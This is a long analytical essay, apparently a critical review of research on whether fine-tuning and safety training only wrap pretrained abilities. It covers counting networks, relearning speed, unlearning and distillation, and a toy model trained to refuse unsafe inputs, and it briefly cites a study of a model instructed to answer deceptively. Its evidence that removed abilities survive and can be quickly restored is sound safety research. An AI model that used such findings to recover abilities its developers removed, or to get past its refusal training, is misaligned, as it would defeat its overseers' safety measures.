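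Pruning almost certainly could not have built the ability to count a's in the same way, because the search was so small. A network like Jain and colleagues' has about 10,000 neurons in their sense of the word, assuming the usual GPT proportions. Specifying which 15 to remove takes about 160 bits, as much information as 20 characters of plain text. A mask that keeps or deletes each of 3 million weights separately can carry 3 million bits. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021) uses a similar measure of a test's complexity, the number of bits needed to specify its parameters. By that standard, removing 15 neurons is a very simple test, and removing one weight is simpler still. A counting algorithm can't fit in 160 bits, so most of it must have been in the network already.

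The same work on subnetworks also proposes, as a control, that a good test should score high on the trained network and low on one with reset weights. Jain and colleagues' results include something close to this, since the same procedure found no wrapper at the middle learning rate when the data had no correlation. A stricter control would prune a network that had never learned to count a's. It would also help to know how pruning affected the other pretraining tasks. Barez and colleagues list specificity, along with necessity and sufficiency, among the things to check when someone claims to have found the parts responsible for a behaviour. If the 15 neurons are only a wrapper on counting, the network should still be just as good at naming the letter 40 places from the end after they are removed.

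Probes provide weaker evidence here than they would for most abilities, because counts are unusually easy to find. An attention head that spreads its attention evenly over the last 40 letters adds an average of their vectors to the residual stream, and the share of a's in that average determines the count. A network might do this without having learned to count a's, or even without any training. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* reports that some algorithmic abilities can be brought out in a randomly initialised transformer by training only its embeddings, the vectors that stand for tokens. Two useful comparisons would therefore be a probe on a network that can't count a's and the control task that Barez and colleagues describe, in which researchers train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and see how much worse it does. Still, the probes did lose accuracy on some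 of the fine-tuned networks, so the count wasn't easy to read everywhere.

Even a perfect probe would not show whether the network uses what the probe finds, and in practice what a probe reads can differ greatly from what the network uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a 9-billion-parameter language model instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They split its activations into 16,384 features and ranked them twice, by how strongly a truth probe read them and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only about 12% of the features near the top of one list were also near the top of the other. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

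How much this matters depends on which claim the probe is meant to support. Jain and colleagues' definition of a capability requires only a linear readout, so the presence of the count of a's is enough to show that the old capability survived. The wrapper claim is stronger because it requires the network to build the new answer from the old one, and therefore to use the count.

Researchers could test this by amnesic probing, which removes the information a probe relies on and measures how the network's behaviour changes. They would erase the count of a's from a network that had learned the shortcut and see whether its answers about b's became much less accurate. As a control, they would also need to erase the same number of randomly chosen directions, as described in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026). The wrapper hypothesis predicts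 that erasing the count would make the answers much worse. The behavioural results make this likely but don't prove it, since they show only that the network is right exactly when the number of a's leads to the right answer.

The choice of task is a more serious limit. A network that answers "count of a's, plus 1" has to compute the count of a's. Fine-tuning on perfectly correlated data therefore favors preserving the old ability, and finding it intact afterwards is not very surprising. A model that learns to refuse a request does not need the answer it withholds. Cases without a shortcut are more informative, and their results are mixed. The sorting network kept its first step and changed its last. The inhibitor could be only partly removed. At the lowest learning rate, pruning found wrappers in low-prior networks regardless of the data, but when the data had no correlation, those networks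 had only half learned the new task, so there had been less pressure on the old one.

Jain and colleagues answer doubts about any single tool by pointing out that several agree, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it first appears. They used attention maps on the compiled networks and probes on the grammar-trained ones, so no network went through all three tests. Pruning and probing also share a weakness, because in both the researchers used the correct number of a's to search for something that would produce that number. If counting is simply easy to recover, both tools would give misleading results.

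The agreement is still convincing because the tools also fail together. With a higher learning rate and no correlation, pruning no longer finds a wrapper in the low-prior networks, the probes get worse at reading the old count, and attention in the compiled network moves to the b's. A flaw that made every network appear to have kept its old ability would not produce that pattern. So the wrapper looks real where fine-tuning can build on the old ability, especially when the fine-tuning is light. The evidence is weaker where fine-tuning only has to suppress that ability. Retraining on the old task offers a fairer comparison there, because researchers can compare how quickly the network recovers the ability with how quickly a network that never had it learns it.

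## Reverse fine-tuning and the speed of recovery

Reverse fine-tuning uses further training as a test of what fine-tuning left behind. For the counting task, the procedure has four steps:

1. Pretrain a network on a mix of tasks that includes counting a's.
2. Fine-tune it to count b's.
3. Train it to count a's again, at a lower learning rate than in step 2, and keep testing it on strings without the planted correlation.
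4. Train a network that has never counted a's on the same task, and compare how long the two take.

Jain and colleagues deliberately lower the learning rate in step 3. A low rate allows only small changes to the weights, so if the old answers still come back, they count this as stronger evidence that the ability was there all along. The comparison network in step 4 has been trained from scratch to count b's, so it can already do some counting.

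### Why speed counts as evidence

The idea that learning speed can reveal how a model is organised comes from research on cause and effect. In *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019) compared two ways of modelling a pair of variables such as rain and open umbrellas. One model learns how often it rains and how likely umbrellas are to be open when it is raining or dry. The other learns how often umbrellas are open and how likely rain is when they are open or closed. Both can fit the same data equally well.

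Suppose the climate becomes wetter. The first model has to change only its estimate of how often it rains, because people still react to rain as they did before. The second has to change all its estimates. If each variable can take $N$ values, the first model must relearn $N-1$ numbers and the second $N^2-1$, or 9 and 99 when $N=10$. In 10,000 simulated runs with ten values, the model with the right causal direction typically adapted faster, and its lead was largest within the first 10 to 20 examples. Bengio and colleagues also proved that the average training gradient is zero for the parts of a model that are still correct after the change.

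By this argument, a fine-tuned network with a wrapper over an intact counter only has to relearn the wrapper, while one that has lost its counter has to rebuild it. The number of retraining steps then indicates how much fine-tuning broke. Jain and colleagues say that results like these could formalize their claim, but they don't work out the derivation, which would not be straightforward. In Bengio and colleagues' models, every part has its own parameters and its own term in the loss, so a mistake in one part doesn't affect the others. But a wrapper in a transformer takes the count as its input, so while the wrapper is wrong, training also changes the weights that do the counting, even if they were already correct.

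There is a more basic problem. Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, asked what determines the speed of adaptation and found that it was mostly distance. For one standard training method, they give this limit on the error that remains after $T$ steps:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\right] \le \frac{c^{-1}\,\lVert \theta^{(0)} - \theta^{*} \rVert^2 + cB^2}{2\sqrt{T}}$$

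Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct ones, $\theta^{(0)}$ is the starting set of weights, $\theta^*$ is the nearest set that solves the task, $B$ limits the size of the gradients, and $c$ sets the learning rate. When two models differ only in where they start, the one that starts closer to a solution has the better guarantee. The correct causal model was much closer when the cause had changed. When the effect had changed, the incorrect model was sometimes closer, and it adapted faster.

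The bound assumes a convex loss, with a single valley and no separate dips. A transformer's loss isn't convex, but the warning still applies. Fast recovery shows only that some nearby set of weights performs the old task, and after light fine-tuning this is nearly guaranteed, because the pretrained weights are nearby. With the kind of optimiser that Jain and colleagues used on the grammar-trained networks, a step moves each weight by roughly the learning rate or less, so ten thousand steps at their lowest rate, $10^{-6}$, could move a weight by only about 0.01. A network that has moved so little could lose a crucial connection and still recover it quickly.

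### Recovery in the counting networks

In a harder version of the test, Jain and colleagues fine-tuned grammar-trained networks for 10,000 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, the average rate in pretraining, and then retrained them at a tenth or a hundredth of that rate. After this fine-tuning, both the low-prior and the high-prior networks with the longest pretraining counted a's correctly in fewer than a quarter of ordinary strings.

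All of the fine-tuned networks recovered the ability to count a's. Those that could already count b's before fine-tuning, a strongly relevant capability, took about 100 to 1,000 steps. Low-prior networks, which had only a weakly relevant capability, took about 3,000. The baseline took about 4,500 and reached perfect accuracy only at the higher of the two retraining rates.

Networks in the strongly relevant case recovered impressively fast. If retraining followed the same schedule as fine-tuning, with a learning rate that climbs for the first 2,000 steps, they recovered while the rate was still at or below half its peak. Some of them, however, had little to recover, because the medium-prior networks still counted a's with over 90% accuracy after fine-tuning if at most half of their fine-tuning strings were correlated. The high-prior networks are the better test, since their accuracy had fallen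 to between 12% and 24%.

The low-prior result is much less impressive. Recovery took 3,000 steps, two-thirds of the baseline's 4,500. At 96 strings a step, that is 288,000 practice examples, which is a lot for an ability that is supposedly intact. The baseline also needed a higher learning rate, so the real gap is somewhat larger than the step counts suggest, but it is still far smaller than the gap for the high-prior networks.

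The low-prior networks' slow recovery also fits the pruning and probing results at this fine-tuning rate, which showed little sign of an intact counter unless the correlation was perfect. Fine-tuning had probably damaged the counter. These networks recovered sooner when their fine-tuning strings had contained the correlation, possibly because the shortcut had kept the old counter in use. The type of fine-tuning data mattered less in the high-prior networks.

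Jain and colleagues report that the compiled counter regained its old ability very quickly, even at an extremely small learning rate, while the baseline needed a larger rate and more steps. Their detailed results show slower recovery in some cases. After fine-tuning the counter at a rate of 0.01, they retrained it at 0.0001. The versions fine-tuned with no correlation or a perfect one recovered to at least 96% accuracy. The versions fine-tuned with the correlation in 20%, 50% or 60% of strings had not recovered by the end of the run, with no listed accuracy above 55%. All the versions recovered when the retraining rate was 0.01.

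Recovery failed altogether in another case, when Jain and colleagues fine-tuned the compiled counter at a learning rate of 0.1. It learned to count b's perfectly, but retraining at 0.001 did not restore its attention to the a's. They conclude that such a high rate damages the original ability. The failure is useful because we could learn nothing about fine-tuning from a test that every network passed. But fine-tuning at 0.1 also moves the network much further from its starting weights, so recovery could have failed because of that distance rather than damage.

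### Training a network to give wrong answers

The fine-tuning so far taught a new task without targeting the old one. A developer who wants to remove a dangerous ability would target it directly, so Jain and colleagues also tried that. They trained the network to answer with the number of b's whenever the instruction was to count a's. They call this method randFT, although the wrong answers aren't random. They then retrained the network to give the right answers and measured how long that took.

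"Fine-Tuning as a Wrapper over Pretrained Abilities" looks most closely at low-prior networks, where recovery had been slowest. Networks that had learned to answer wrongly recovered about as fast as those that had only learned to count b's. Both were faster than the baseline and than a new network learning to count a's from scratch. The comparison was slightly unfair to the retrained networks, because the baseline had not first been trained to give wrong answers. In most settings, probes could still read the number of a's, as they could after ordinary fine-tuning.

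Unlike a network that relies on the shortcut, a network that must report the number of b's doesn't need to keep counting a's, at least when the two numbers are unrelated. The old count could have decayed, but it mostly survived. The test is still some way from real safety training. A high-prior network can already count b's, so it can learn the wrong answers just by treating one instruction as another, without changing either counter. And low-prior networks still recover slowly, taking 3,000 steps, even though targeted removal works no better than ordinary fine-tuning.

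### Plot twists in children's stories

Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment with models that write English. They used TinyStories-Instruct, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each story follows an instruction that can include a summary, some words to use, and up to three features, such as dialogue, a bad ending or a plot twist. The twists are gentle; in one example, an old train engine is asleep on the tracks when "something unexpected happened" and a big wind blows him off.

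The models had 91 million parameters and 12 layers. After 30,000 steps of pretraining they could write coherent stories of several paragraphs from an instruction. The researchers then tried to train the twists out in three ways:

- Filtering: they fine-tuned the model on stories without twists.
- Filtering with randomisation: they also added "Twist" to the instructions of some stories that had none, so that the model learned to ignore the request.
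- Filtering with mix and match: they also took instructions that asked for foreshadowing and replaced that word with "Twist", so that the model learned to give the word another meaning.

As a control, they pretrained a model on the same kind of data with every twist story removed. Finally they trained all the models on stories that did have twists, and at several points asked each model for stories with a twist. A version of GPT-3.5, fine-tuned to recognise twists with 92% accuracy, judged the results. The share of stories with a twist was:

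| Method | Fine-tuning rate | 0 steps | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | higher | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Filtering with randomisation | higher | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Filtering with mix and match | higher | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Filtering | lower | 69% | 88% | 75% | 94% |
| Filtering with randomisation | lower | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Filtering with mix and match | lower | 50% | 81% | 62% | 81% |
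| Control, no twists in pretraining | – | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Jain and colleagues conclude from this that the fine-tuned models relearned twists with far less data than the control. The first column weakens that conclusion. They write that most methods brought the share of twists close to zero, but three of the six fine-tuned models were still writing twists in 44% to 69% of stories when retraining began, and a fourth in 31%. Those models had a head start because the removal hadn't worked. This isn't surprising for plain filtering, because nothing teaches the model to refuse a twist if no fine-tuning instruction asks for one.

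Only randomisation brought models down to the control's starting level of twists in 12% of stories, which is close to what the judge's mistakes alone might produce. The two models it was used on are therefore the fair comparison with the control. After 300 steps, they wrote twists in 69% and 81% of stories, compared with 44% for the control. After 3,000 steps, the control had caught up.

The numbers are also very noisy. All but one of the 28 percentages are multiples of 1/16, rounded to the nearest percent, which suggests that each was computed from only 16 stories. If so, 44% versus 31% after 30 steps is seven stories versus five. The small sample would also explain why one model seems to go from 88% to 50% and then to 75%. With so few stories, the lead at 300 steps is suggestive at best.

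The loss curves are better evidence because they average over every word instead of relying on one yes-or-no judgement per story. Jain and colleagues measured how well each model predicted the words of stories with twists. The fine-tuned models' loss fell quickly, within 30 to 300 steps. The control's loss fell more slowly and never reached the same level.

By 3,000 steps, the control wrote twists as often as most of the other models but was still worse at predicting stories that contained them. Both can be true because a model can easily learn to add some surprising event to a story, but it needs to see many such stories to predict how they usually go. The fine-tuned models had kept something from the twist stories in their pretraining that the control couldn't learn during its later training. We can't tell from the curves whether this was a general ability to write twists or a large stock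 of familiar plots.

Jain and colleagues also trained probes to detect whether a story contained a twist from the average activations over its last ten tokens. The model pretrained with twists served as the upper reference point and the control as the lower one. After fine-tuning at the lower learning rate, the probes did nearly as well as on the original model, with every fine-tuning method. At the higher rate, they did somewhat worse. Probes for foreshadowing, moral values and bad endings did about equally well on all the models, including the control, so the small drop in performance was specific to twists.

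These probes test whether a model can recognise a twist in a finished story. Jain and colleagues argue that a model needs this ability to write such stories, which seems right, but a reader can recognise a twist without being able to invent one. The probes are therefore evidence that the ability to recognise twists survives fine-tuning, and we have to rely on the retraining for evidence that the ability to write them survives too.

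### A good starting point or an intact ability

A network may relearn a task quickly because it still computes most of the answer, or because its other abilities make the task easy to learn, just as a Spanish speaker might pick up Portuguese in three months without having known it before. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to know how fast a network learns an ability it hadn't been taught before.

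In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) measured this with models that predict chess moves. In about 7% of positions, the player to move is in check and has to get the king out of danger. The researchers left these positions in the games but removed the replies from the training loss, so the models weren't trained to predict them. When the researchers later put the replies back into the loss, the most advanced models reached a set level of skill with less than 1% of the data that a new model needed, or 3% to 8% counting a short warm-up beforehand.

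Beating a blank network is therefore weak evidence that a model once had an ability, and a small weight change isn't strong evidence of a wrapper. In one of the larger chess models, a change equal to 1.5% of the size of the weights supplied the missing skill, and the researchers could copy that change into later versions of the model without further training.

The chess models, however, had already learned a good deal about king safety from other positions and mostly lacked the rule that they must respond to check. Marosi and Antal tested how specific this advantage was by teaching the same models a scrambled rule, with the labels of the moves systematically swapped. A new model learned the true and the scrambled rule at nearly the same speed, but the models that already knew chess needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data for the scrambled rule as for the true one. This suggests that they learned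 the true rule fast because they already had most of the parts of the skill, not because they learned everything fast.

Having learned the skill before also made a difference. Marosi and Antal taught some models to answer check and then removed the skill, either by withdrawing the replies from training or by unlearning. Starting from the same level, models that had never had the skill needed 5 to 20 times as much data to learn it as these models needed to relearn it. The ratio was 4 to 11 in models of chemical formulas. It was only 0.8 to 2.7 for subject–verb agreement in models of web text, but the removal methods hadn't brought that skill down to the level of a model that never had it.

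The paper's most convincing result is that chess models recovered a lost skill without retraining on it. The models had unlearned how to respond to check through gradient ascent, which is training that deliberately raises the loss. Ordinary training then continued on data that contained no replies to check. Within 12 steps, the models put 81% to 91% of the relevant probability on legal escapes, while models that had never learned the skill moved by less than 3 percentage points. The new data can't have taught the skill, so it must still have been in the weights.

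*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) keeps a model's behaviour but replaces its weights. Language models that had unlearned Korean, or multiplication and division, relearned them quickly. A new, randomly initialised model trained to imitate the unlearned one behaved the same way but relearned much more slowly. The difference must come from something in the original weights that doesn't appear in the output, which could be either a working ability or just weights close to those that would produce one.

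Jain and colleagues' controls deal with part of the problem. Their counting baseline rules out the idea that any network that can count one letter will learn to count another just as fast, and their story control rules out a general ability to write stories as the explanation for fast recovery. But the counting baseline may have had narrower training, since they describe it as trained from scratch to count b's, whereas the networks they compared it with were trained on five families of tasks. Also, neither control is as close in weight space to a network with the old ability as the fine-tuned network is, so neither can show whether the fine-tuned network still has the ability or is only close to a network that has it.

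Under the low and medium priors, the network is never trained to count c's during pretraining, even though c's appear throughout the text. Researchers could train one copy of the fine-tuned network to count a's and another to count c's. If both copies learned equally fast, the speed would reflect a general ability to count. If the copy trained on a's learned much faster, its speed would reflect something specific to a's, much as with the scrambled rule in chess.

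Relearning speed can also mislead in the opposite direction. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on a grammar with four levels of rules, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of the rules. The networks soon stopped using the other half. When the researchers brought back the full grammar, the networks generally relearned the missing rules at the upper three levels faster than a new network would learn them, as long as the fine-tuning hadn't gone on too long. They relearned the lowest-level rules more slowly than a new network would, however early retraining began.

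The slow recovery can't mean that the lowest rules had been erased, because probes could still read the relevant symbols almost perfectly after all but the longest fine-tuning. A new network learns those rules in very few steps, while the fine-tuned network first has to undo its training to avoid them. Relearning time also began to rise at every level while the probes were still accurate. These relearning times come from a single run, but they show that slow recovery is poor evidence of deletion, because speed depends on how strongly fine-tuning suppressed an ability as well as on how much of it is left.

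Luo and colleagues ran a similar test on a 34-million-parameter model of English and French, with a control that had learned only English. They fine-tuned the bilingual model on English and then trained it on both languages again. After 100 steps of fine-tuning, the model had nearly stopped writing French, but it recovered the language almost immediately when retrained. After 1,000 steps, it needed almost as much training to recover French as the English-only control needed to learn it. Fine-tuning for 1% of the 100,000 pretraining steps, at a tenth of the peak learning rate, had therefore removed most of the advantage of having learned French before.

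## How safety training separates unsafe inputs in a small model

In the counting experiments, fine-tuning changed how a network answered one kind of question. Safety training is more selective, because the model has to refuse some inputs and still answer others that look much the same. Samyak Jain and Ekdeep Singh Lubana, who both worked on the counting experiments, studied this with a largely new team in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*. They again used an artificial language, and trained a network of about the same size to refuse inputs they had defined as unsafe. Then they looked at how the weights had changed and which inputs the change affected.

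### A language with unsafe combinations

Whether a request is dangerous depends on both the verb and the noun. A request to design a bomb is dangerous, but a request to design a cycle or for the history of bombs is not. Jain and colleagues therefore built each input from operators, which represent the task, and operands, which represent what the task is applied to.

The operand is a string of 15 to 25 tokens from a probabilistic grammar. The operators are twelve task tokens, each standing for a one-to-one mapping of the vocabulary onto itself. Every input contains two task tokens, and the network has to apply one mapping and then the other to each token of the string. If the vocabulary were only p, q, r and s, the first mapping might move every letter one step along, with s returning to p, and the second might swap p with s and q with r. The string "p r q" would become "q s r" after the first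 mapping and "r p q" after the second.

A network could learn this task as a letter-by-letter lookup table and ignore the rest of the string. To prevent that, the researchers pretrained it on four grammars in which the same task token stood for different mappings, so the network had to infer the grammar from the surrounding text. Safety training used only the first grammar.

The labels "safe" and "unsafe" depend on the grammar's hidden symbols. The grammar has six levels, and Jain and colleagues divided the symbols at the third level into a safe-dominant and an unsafe-dominant group, roughly the cycles and the bombs. In safety training each text grows from one of these symbols, so it belongs to one group or the other. Ten of the task tokens appear at this stage, and the rules for them work out as follows:

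| Number of task tokens | With safe-dominant text | With unsafe-dominant text | Rough English equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | safe | safe | "provide the history of" |
| 6 | safe | unsafe | "design" |
| 2 | unsafe | unsafe | "destroy" |

An input is safe when both of its tasks are safe for its text, and unsafe when both are unsafe. Mixed pairs don't occur in safety training. This gives the network a partial shortcut, because one task from the first row of the table is enough to make the input safe, whatever the text, and one from the last row is enough to make it unsafe. The label depends on the combination of tasks and text only when both tasks come from the middle row, which happens in at most a little over half of the inputs if the researchers drew tasks evenly. Safety in this language therefore depends less on context than the bomb example suggests.

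For an unsafe input, the correct response is the null token at every output position. This output represents chatbot refusals, which vary little from one request to the next.

### Three training methods

Jain and colleagues first combined pretraining and instruction fine-tuning in a single run of 100,000 steps, which began mostly with text prediction and gradually shifted towards the mapping tasks. The learning rate peaked at $10^{-3}$. They then ran safety training for 10,000 steps, starting at a lower rate of $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-5}$.

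Each safety example has an input $x$, a preferred answer $y^p$ and a less preferred answer $y^l$. For an unsafe input, $y^p$ is the row of null tokens and $y^l$ is the correctly mapped string. For a safe input, the preference is reversed. $\ell_\theta(y)$ denotes the loss of the network with weights $\theta$ on an answer $y$.

Supervised safety fine-tuning uses only the preferred answers and minimises

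$$\ell_\theta(y^p).$$

Unlearning also pushes against the other answer, with a constant $\gamma$ that sets how hard it pushes:

$$\ell_\theta(y^p) - \gamma\, \ell_\theta(y^l).$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) compares the network with a frozen copy from before safety training. With $\ell_{\mathrm{IT}}$ for the loss of that copy, it maximises

$$\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\ell_{\mathrm{IT}}(y^p) - \ell_\theta(y^p)\big] - \gamma\big[\ell_{\mathrm{IT}}(y^l) - \ell_\theta(y^l)\big]\Big),$$

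where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The first bracket is the improvement on the preferred answer since training began, and the second is the improvement on the other answer. DPO rewards the first and penalises the second. In practice the push against the unwanted answer was weak. Jain and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.1 or 0.01 for unlearning, and for DPO they made it ten or fifty times smaller than $\beta$.

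Even a weak unlearning term changes which outputs training favors. Suppose two networks both give the null token a probability of 90% at some position, but the first gives the old mapped token 9% and the second gives it only 1%. Supervised training assigns both the same loss, 0.11, because it uses only the null token's probability. Unlearning with $\gamma = 0.1$ gives the first network a loss of about −0.14 and the second −0.36, so training keeps lowering the old token's probability even after the network has learned to refuse.

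Safety training with all three methods worked almost perfectly on ordinary test inputs. That was partly by design, since the researchers had picked $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to get close to 100% on both safe and unsafe inputs. The table gives the share of correct output tokens:

| Method | Learning rate | Safe inputs, mapped answer | Unsafe inputs, null token | Unsafe inputs, mapped answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
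| Supervised | higher | 99.9% | 99.8% | 51.6% |
| Supervised | lower | 99.7% | 100.0% | 72.8% |
| DPO | higher | 98.6% | 99.6% | 11.8% |
| DPO | lower | 98.7% | 100.0% | 40.7% |
| Unlearning | higher | 99.8% | 99.9% | 5.0% |
| Unlearning | lower | 99.7% | 99.9% | 31.2% |

### The puzzle in the last column

The last two columns can't both describe the same predictions. If a network outputs the null token at 99.6% of positions, it can output the mapped answer at no more than 0.4%, but the table lists 11.8%. Jain and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

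The columns may use different inputs. The definition of the null score mentions unsafe inputs "from the same distribution used for safety fine-tuning", but the other score has no such note. If the last column comes from less familiar unsafe inputs, it measures how often the refusal failed to generalise.

The other possibility is that the inputs are the same but the context differs. Programs that score a language model token by token often feed it the correct answer so far and check the next token. If the correct answer is a row of nulls, the network is given nulls and adds another, but if it is the mapped string, the network is given the start of a compliant response and may continue it. This would explain the order of the methods. Supervised training never shows the network an unsafe input followed by part of a mapped answer, so it doesn't train the network to refuse halfway through. Unlearning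 and DPO lower the probability of the whole mapped answer, including later tokens, and their scores in the last column are much lower. From the pattern alone, I think this reading is likelier, but the pattern also fits the idea that supervised training generalises worst.

The two readings have different implications for whether fine-tuning is only a wrapper over pretrained abilities. On the second reading, the network after supervised training at the lower rate still maps 73% of the tokens in unsafe inputs correctly once something has started it off. With dozens of possible tokens, it could hardly do that by chance, so the old mapping would have to be largely intact. On the first reading, the column has little to do with what happens inside the network when it refuses. Jain and colleagues released their code, so another team could check which inputs and context the evaluation used.

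### Safe and unsafe inputs form clusters

To refuse one group of inputs and answer the other, the network has to treat them differently somewhere. Jain and colleagues looked for the place by comparing activations in the MLP of each block. They averaged the activations of many safe inputs to get a central point $\mu^S$, did the same for unsafe inputs to get $\mu^U$, and computed for each input

$$\tau(x) = \lVert a(x) - \mu^U \rVert - \lVert a(x) - \mu^S \rVert,$$

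where $a(x)$ is the input's own activation. An input that lies 5 units from the unsafe centre and 2 from the safe one has a $\tau$ of 3. A negative value means that it lies nearer the unsafe centre.

After safety training, $\tau$ was clearly positive for safe inputs and negative for unsafe ones, especially in the deeper blocks. The gap was wider after DPO and unlearning than after supervised training, and wider at the higher learning rate.

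The researchers use the labels to compute the two centres, so $\tau$ can show a division that wouldn't be noticeable without the labels. They therefore also ran k-means, which groups points by distance alone. In the later blocks it recovered the safe and unsafe groups well, again most clearly after the stronger methods. A measure that compares the distance between the two groups with the spread inside each also rose with safety training, so the clusters hadn't moved apart merely because all the activations had grown.

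Some clustering was bound to appear, because the network outputs a fixed token for one group and a varied string for the other, and the last blocks have to prepare those outputs. A more useful finding is that, among the safety-trained networks, those with more distant cluster centres resisted unsafe requests better. The researchers saw no such relationship before safety training. This is still a correlation, and a stronger training method could plausibly produce both the distance and the safety.

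### What the weight change adds

Jain and colleagues next examined the weights themselves. Let $W_{\mathrm{IT}}$ be the first matrix of an MLP before safety training and $W_{\mathrm{ST}}$ the same matrix afterwards. The weight update is

$$\Delta W = W_{\mathrm{ST}} - W_{\mathrm{IT}}.$$

For any vector $a$ that enters the matrix, the new output is the old output plus the update's contribution, $W_{\mathrm{IT}}\,a + \Delta W\,a$. The researchers could therefore examine the direction of $\Delta W\,a$ and which inputs make it large. They mostly studied the last two blocks, where the clusters were clearest.

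A very small example has all the pieces. Suppose the old matrix turns two numbers into three by sending $(x, y)$ to $(x, y, 0)$. Safety training adds $3y$ to the third coordinate:

$$W_{\mathrm{IT}} = \begin{bmatrix} 1&0\\0&1\\0&0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W = \begin{bmatrix} 0&0\\0&0\\0&3 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Let $(1, 0)$ be a safe input and $(0, 1)$ an unsafe one. After safety training, the safe input still gives $(1, 0, 0)$, but the unsafe input's output changes from $(0, 1, 0)$ to $(0, 1, 3)$, with the first two coordinates unchanged. A later layer can then trigger a refusal whenever the third coordinate isn't zero, which never happens for safe inputs.

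The column space of a matrix is the set of all outputs it can produce. For the old matrix here, that means every vector whose third entry is zero. The directions at right angles to the column space make up the left null space, in this case the third axis, and the old matrix can't produce any output along them. In the paper's measurements, which concern the left null space, safety training makes unsafe inputs produce extra output in directions that the old weights left empty. The abstract describes this as moving unsafe inputs into the "null space" of the weights, which could be misread as saying that the weights now send those inputs to zero, because the ordinary null space of a matrix is the set of inputs that it sends to zero.

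To measure this in a real matrix, the researchers split the update into simple pieces by singular value decomposition:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top.$$

Each piece measures how far the incoming vector points along $v_i$, multiplies the result by a strength $\sigma_i$, and outputs it along $u_i$. The toy update has a single piece, with $v_1 = (0, 1)$, $\sigma_1 = 3$ and $u_1 = (0, 0, 1)$. For each output direction $u_i$, they took the sine of its angle to the old column space. The sine is 0 if the old matrix could already produce outputs in that direction and 1 if the direction is perpendicular to all of the old matrix's outputs, as in the toy case.

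The sines grew slowly over the 10,000 steps of safety training and were very large by the end, much larger than in a comparison network given further instruction training without null tokens.

Without the comparison network, the result would mean little. This matrix turns 192 numbers into 768, so its outputs can fill at most 192 of the 768 available dimensions. At least 576 lie outside its column space to begin with. An update pointing in a random direction would have a sine of about

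$$\sqrt{576/768} \approx 0.87,$$

which already looks like a strong departure from the old weights. The informative part is that further instruction training kept closer to the old column space and safety training did not.

The researchers found the same pattern in the second matrix of the MLP, which turns the 768 numbers back into 192. I find this more persuasive because a matrix with so many inputs can usually reach nearly all of its 192 output dimensions, so a random update would have little room outside them. However, the calculation leaves out the weakest 1% of the old matrix, measured by its squared singular values, so a direction can count as "outside" even if the old matrix used it a little.

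The comparison network continued training on a skill it already had, while the safety-trained networks had to learn a new response. The contrast may therefore reflect learning something new rather than learning to refuse. A better control would train the network to answer some harmless group of inputs with a fixed token. The toy network has no concept of harm, and its training would have been the same whatever the null token was called. In larger language models, *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) found no set of weight directions that belonged to safety alone.

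### Which inputs the update responds to

An update that writes in a new direction would be a poor safety measure if it wrote there for every input. So Jain and colleagues took the vector entering the matrix at the last text token, where the network is about to give its first output, scaled it to length 1, and computed

$$\sigma_i\, v_i^\top a$$

for the strongest pieces of the update. In the small example this is 0 for the safe input $(1, 0)$ and 3 for the unsafe input $(0, 1)$. An input halfway between them in direction would get about 2.1.

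The trained networks behaved much like the example. The few strongest pieces responded to unsafe inputs but hardly at all to safe ones. This difference was larger with DPO than with supervised training, and larger at the higher learning rate. It grew during training as the response to unsafe inputs rose and the response to safe ones stayed low. Neurons closely aligned with the strongest input direction contributed most to the extra signal.

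The measurements so far concern single matrices, and later layers could cancel what one matrix adds. The researchers therefore compared whole sets of activations before and after safety training, block by block. For unsafe inputs, the new activations extended further outside the space occupied by the old ones in later blocks. There was no such trend for safe inputs. The signal evidently wasn't lost on the way to the output, and the update in each block probably added to it.

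Both findings depend on how the inputs are worded. An unsafe request in an unfamiliar form may have only a small component along the directions $v_i$, in which case the network answers it as it did before safety training.

### One dominant direction

Safety training also changed how unsafe inputs differ from one another. For each group, Jain and colleagues computed the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how much the activations vary around their average and in which directions. They then divided the matrix's largest singular value by its nuclear norm, the sum of all its singular values. This ratio is the share of the total variance that lies along a single line.

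After DPO at the higher rate, one direction accounted for about 62% of the variance among unsafe inputs and only 12% among safe ones. The share for unsafe inputs rose during training, while the shape of the safe cluster stayed roughly the same. This makes sense because a refusal is always the same token, while the network needs many directions to track which of many tokens comes next when it answers a safe input.

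The network could keep all the details of unsafe inputs, including whatever it would need to compute the old mapping, and still have 62% of the variance in one direction. If the unsafe activations originally had 100 units of variance spread over many directions, and training added one new direction with 163 units, that direction would hold 163 of 263 units, or 62%, with the original 100 units intact. Jain and colleagues also report that the unsafe cluster has a lower effective rank, meaning that fewer directions are needed to cover 99% of the squared singular values. One very large direction would lower that count too, even if none of the others had shrunk.

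The paper's analysis mainly shows that the largest value changed the most, which fits the addition of a new signal at least as well as the loss of old ones. To tell these apart, we would need the absolute variance in the other directions before and after training.

### Turning the update up and down

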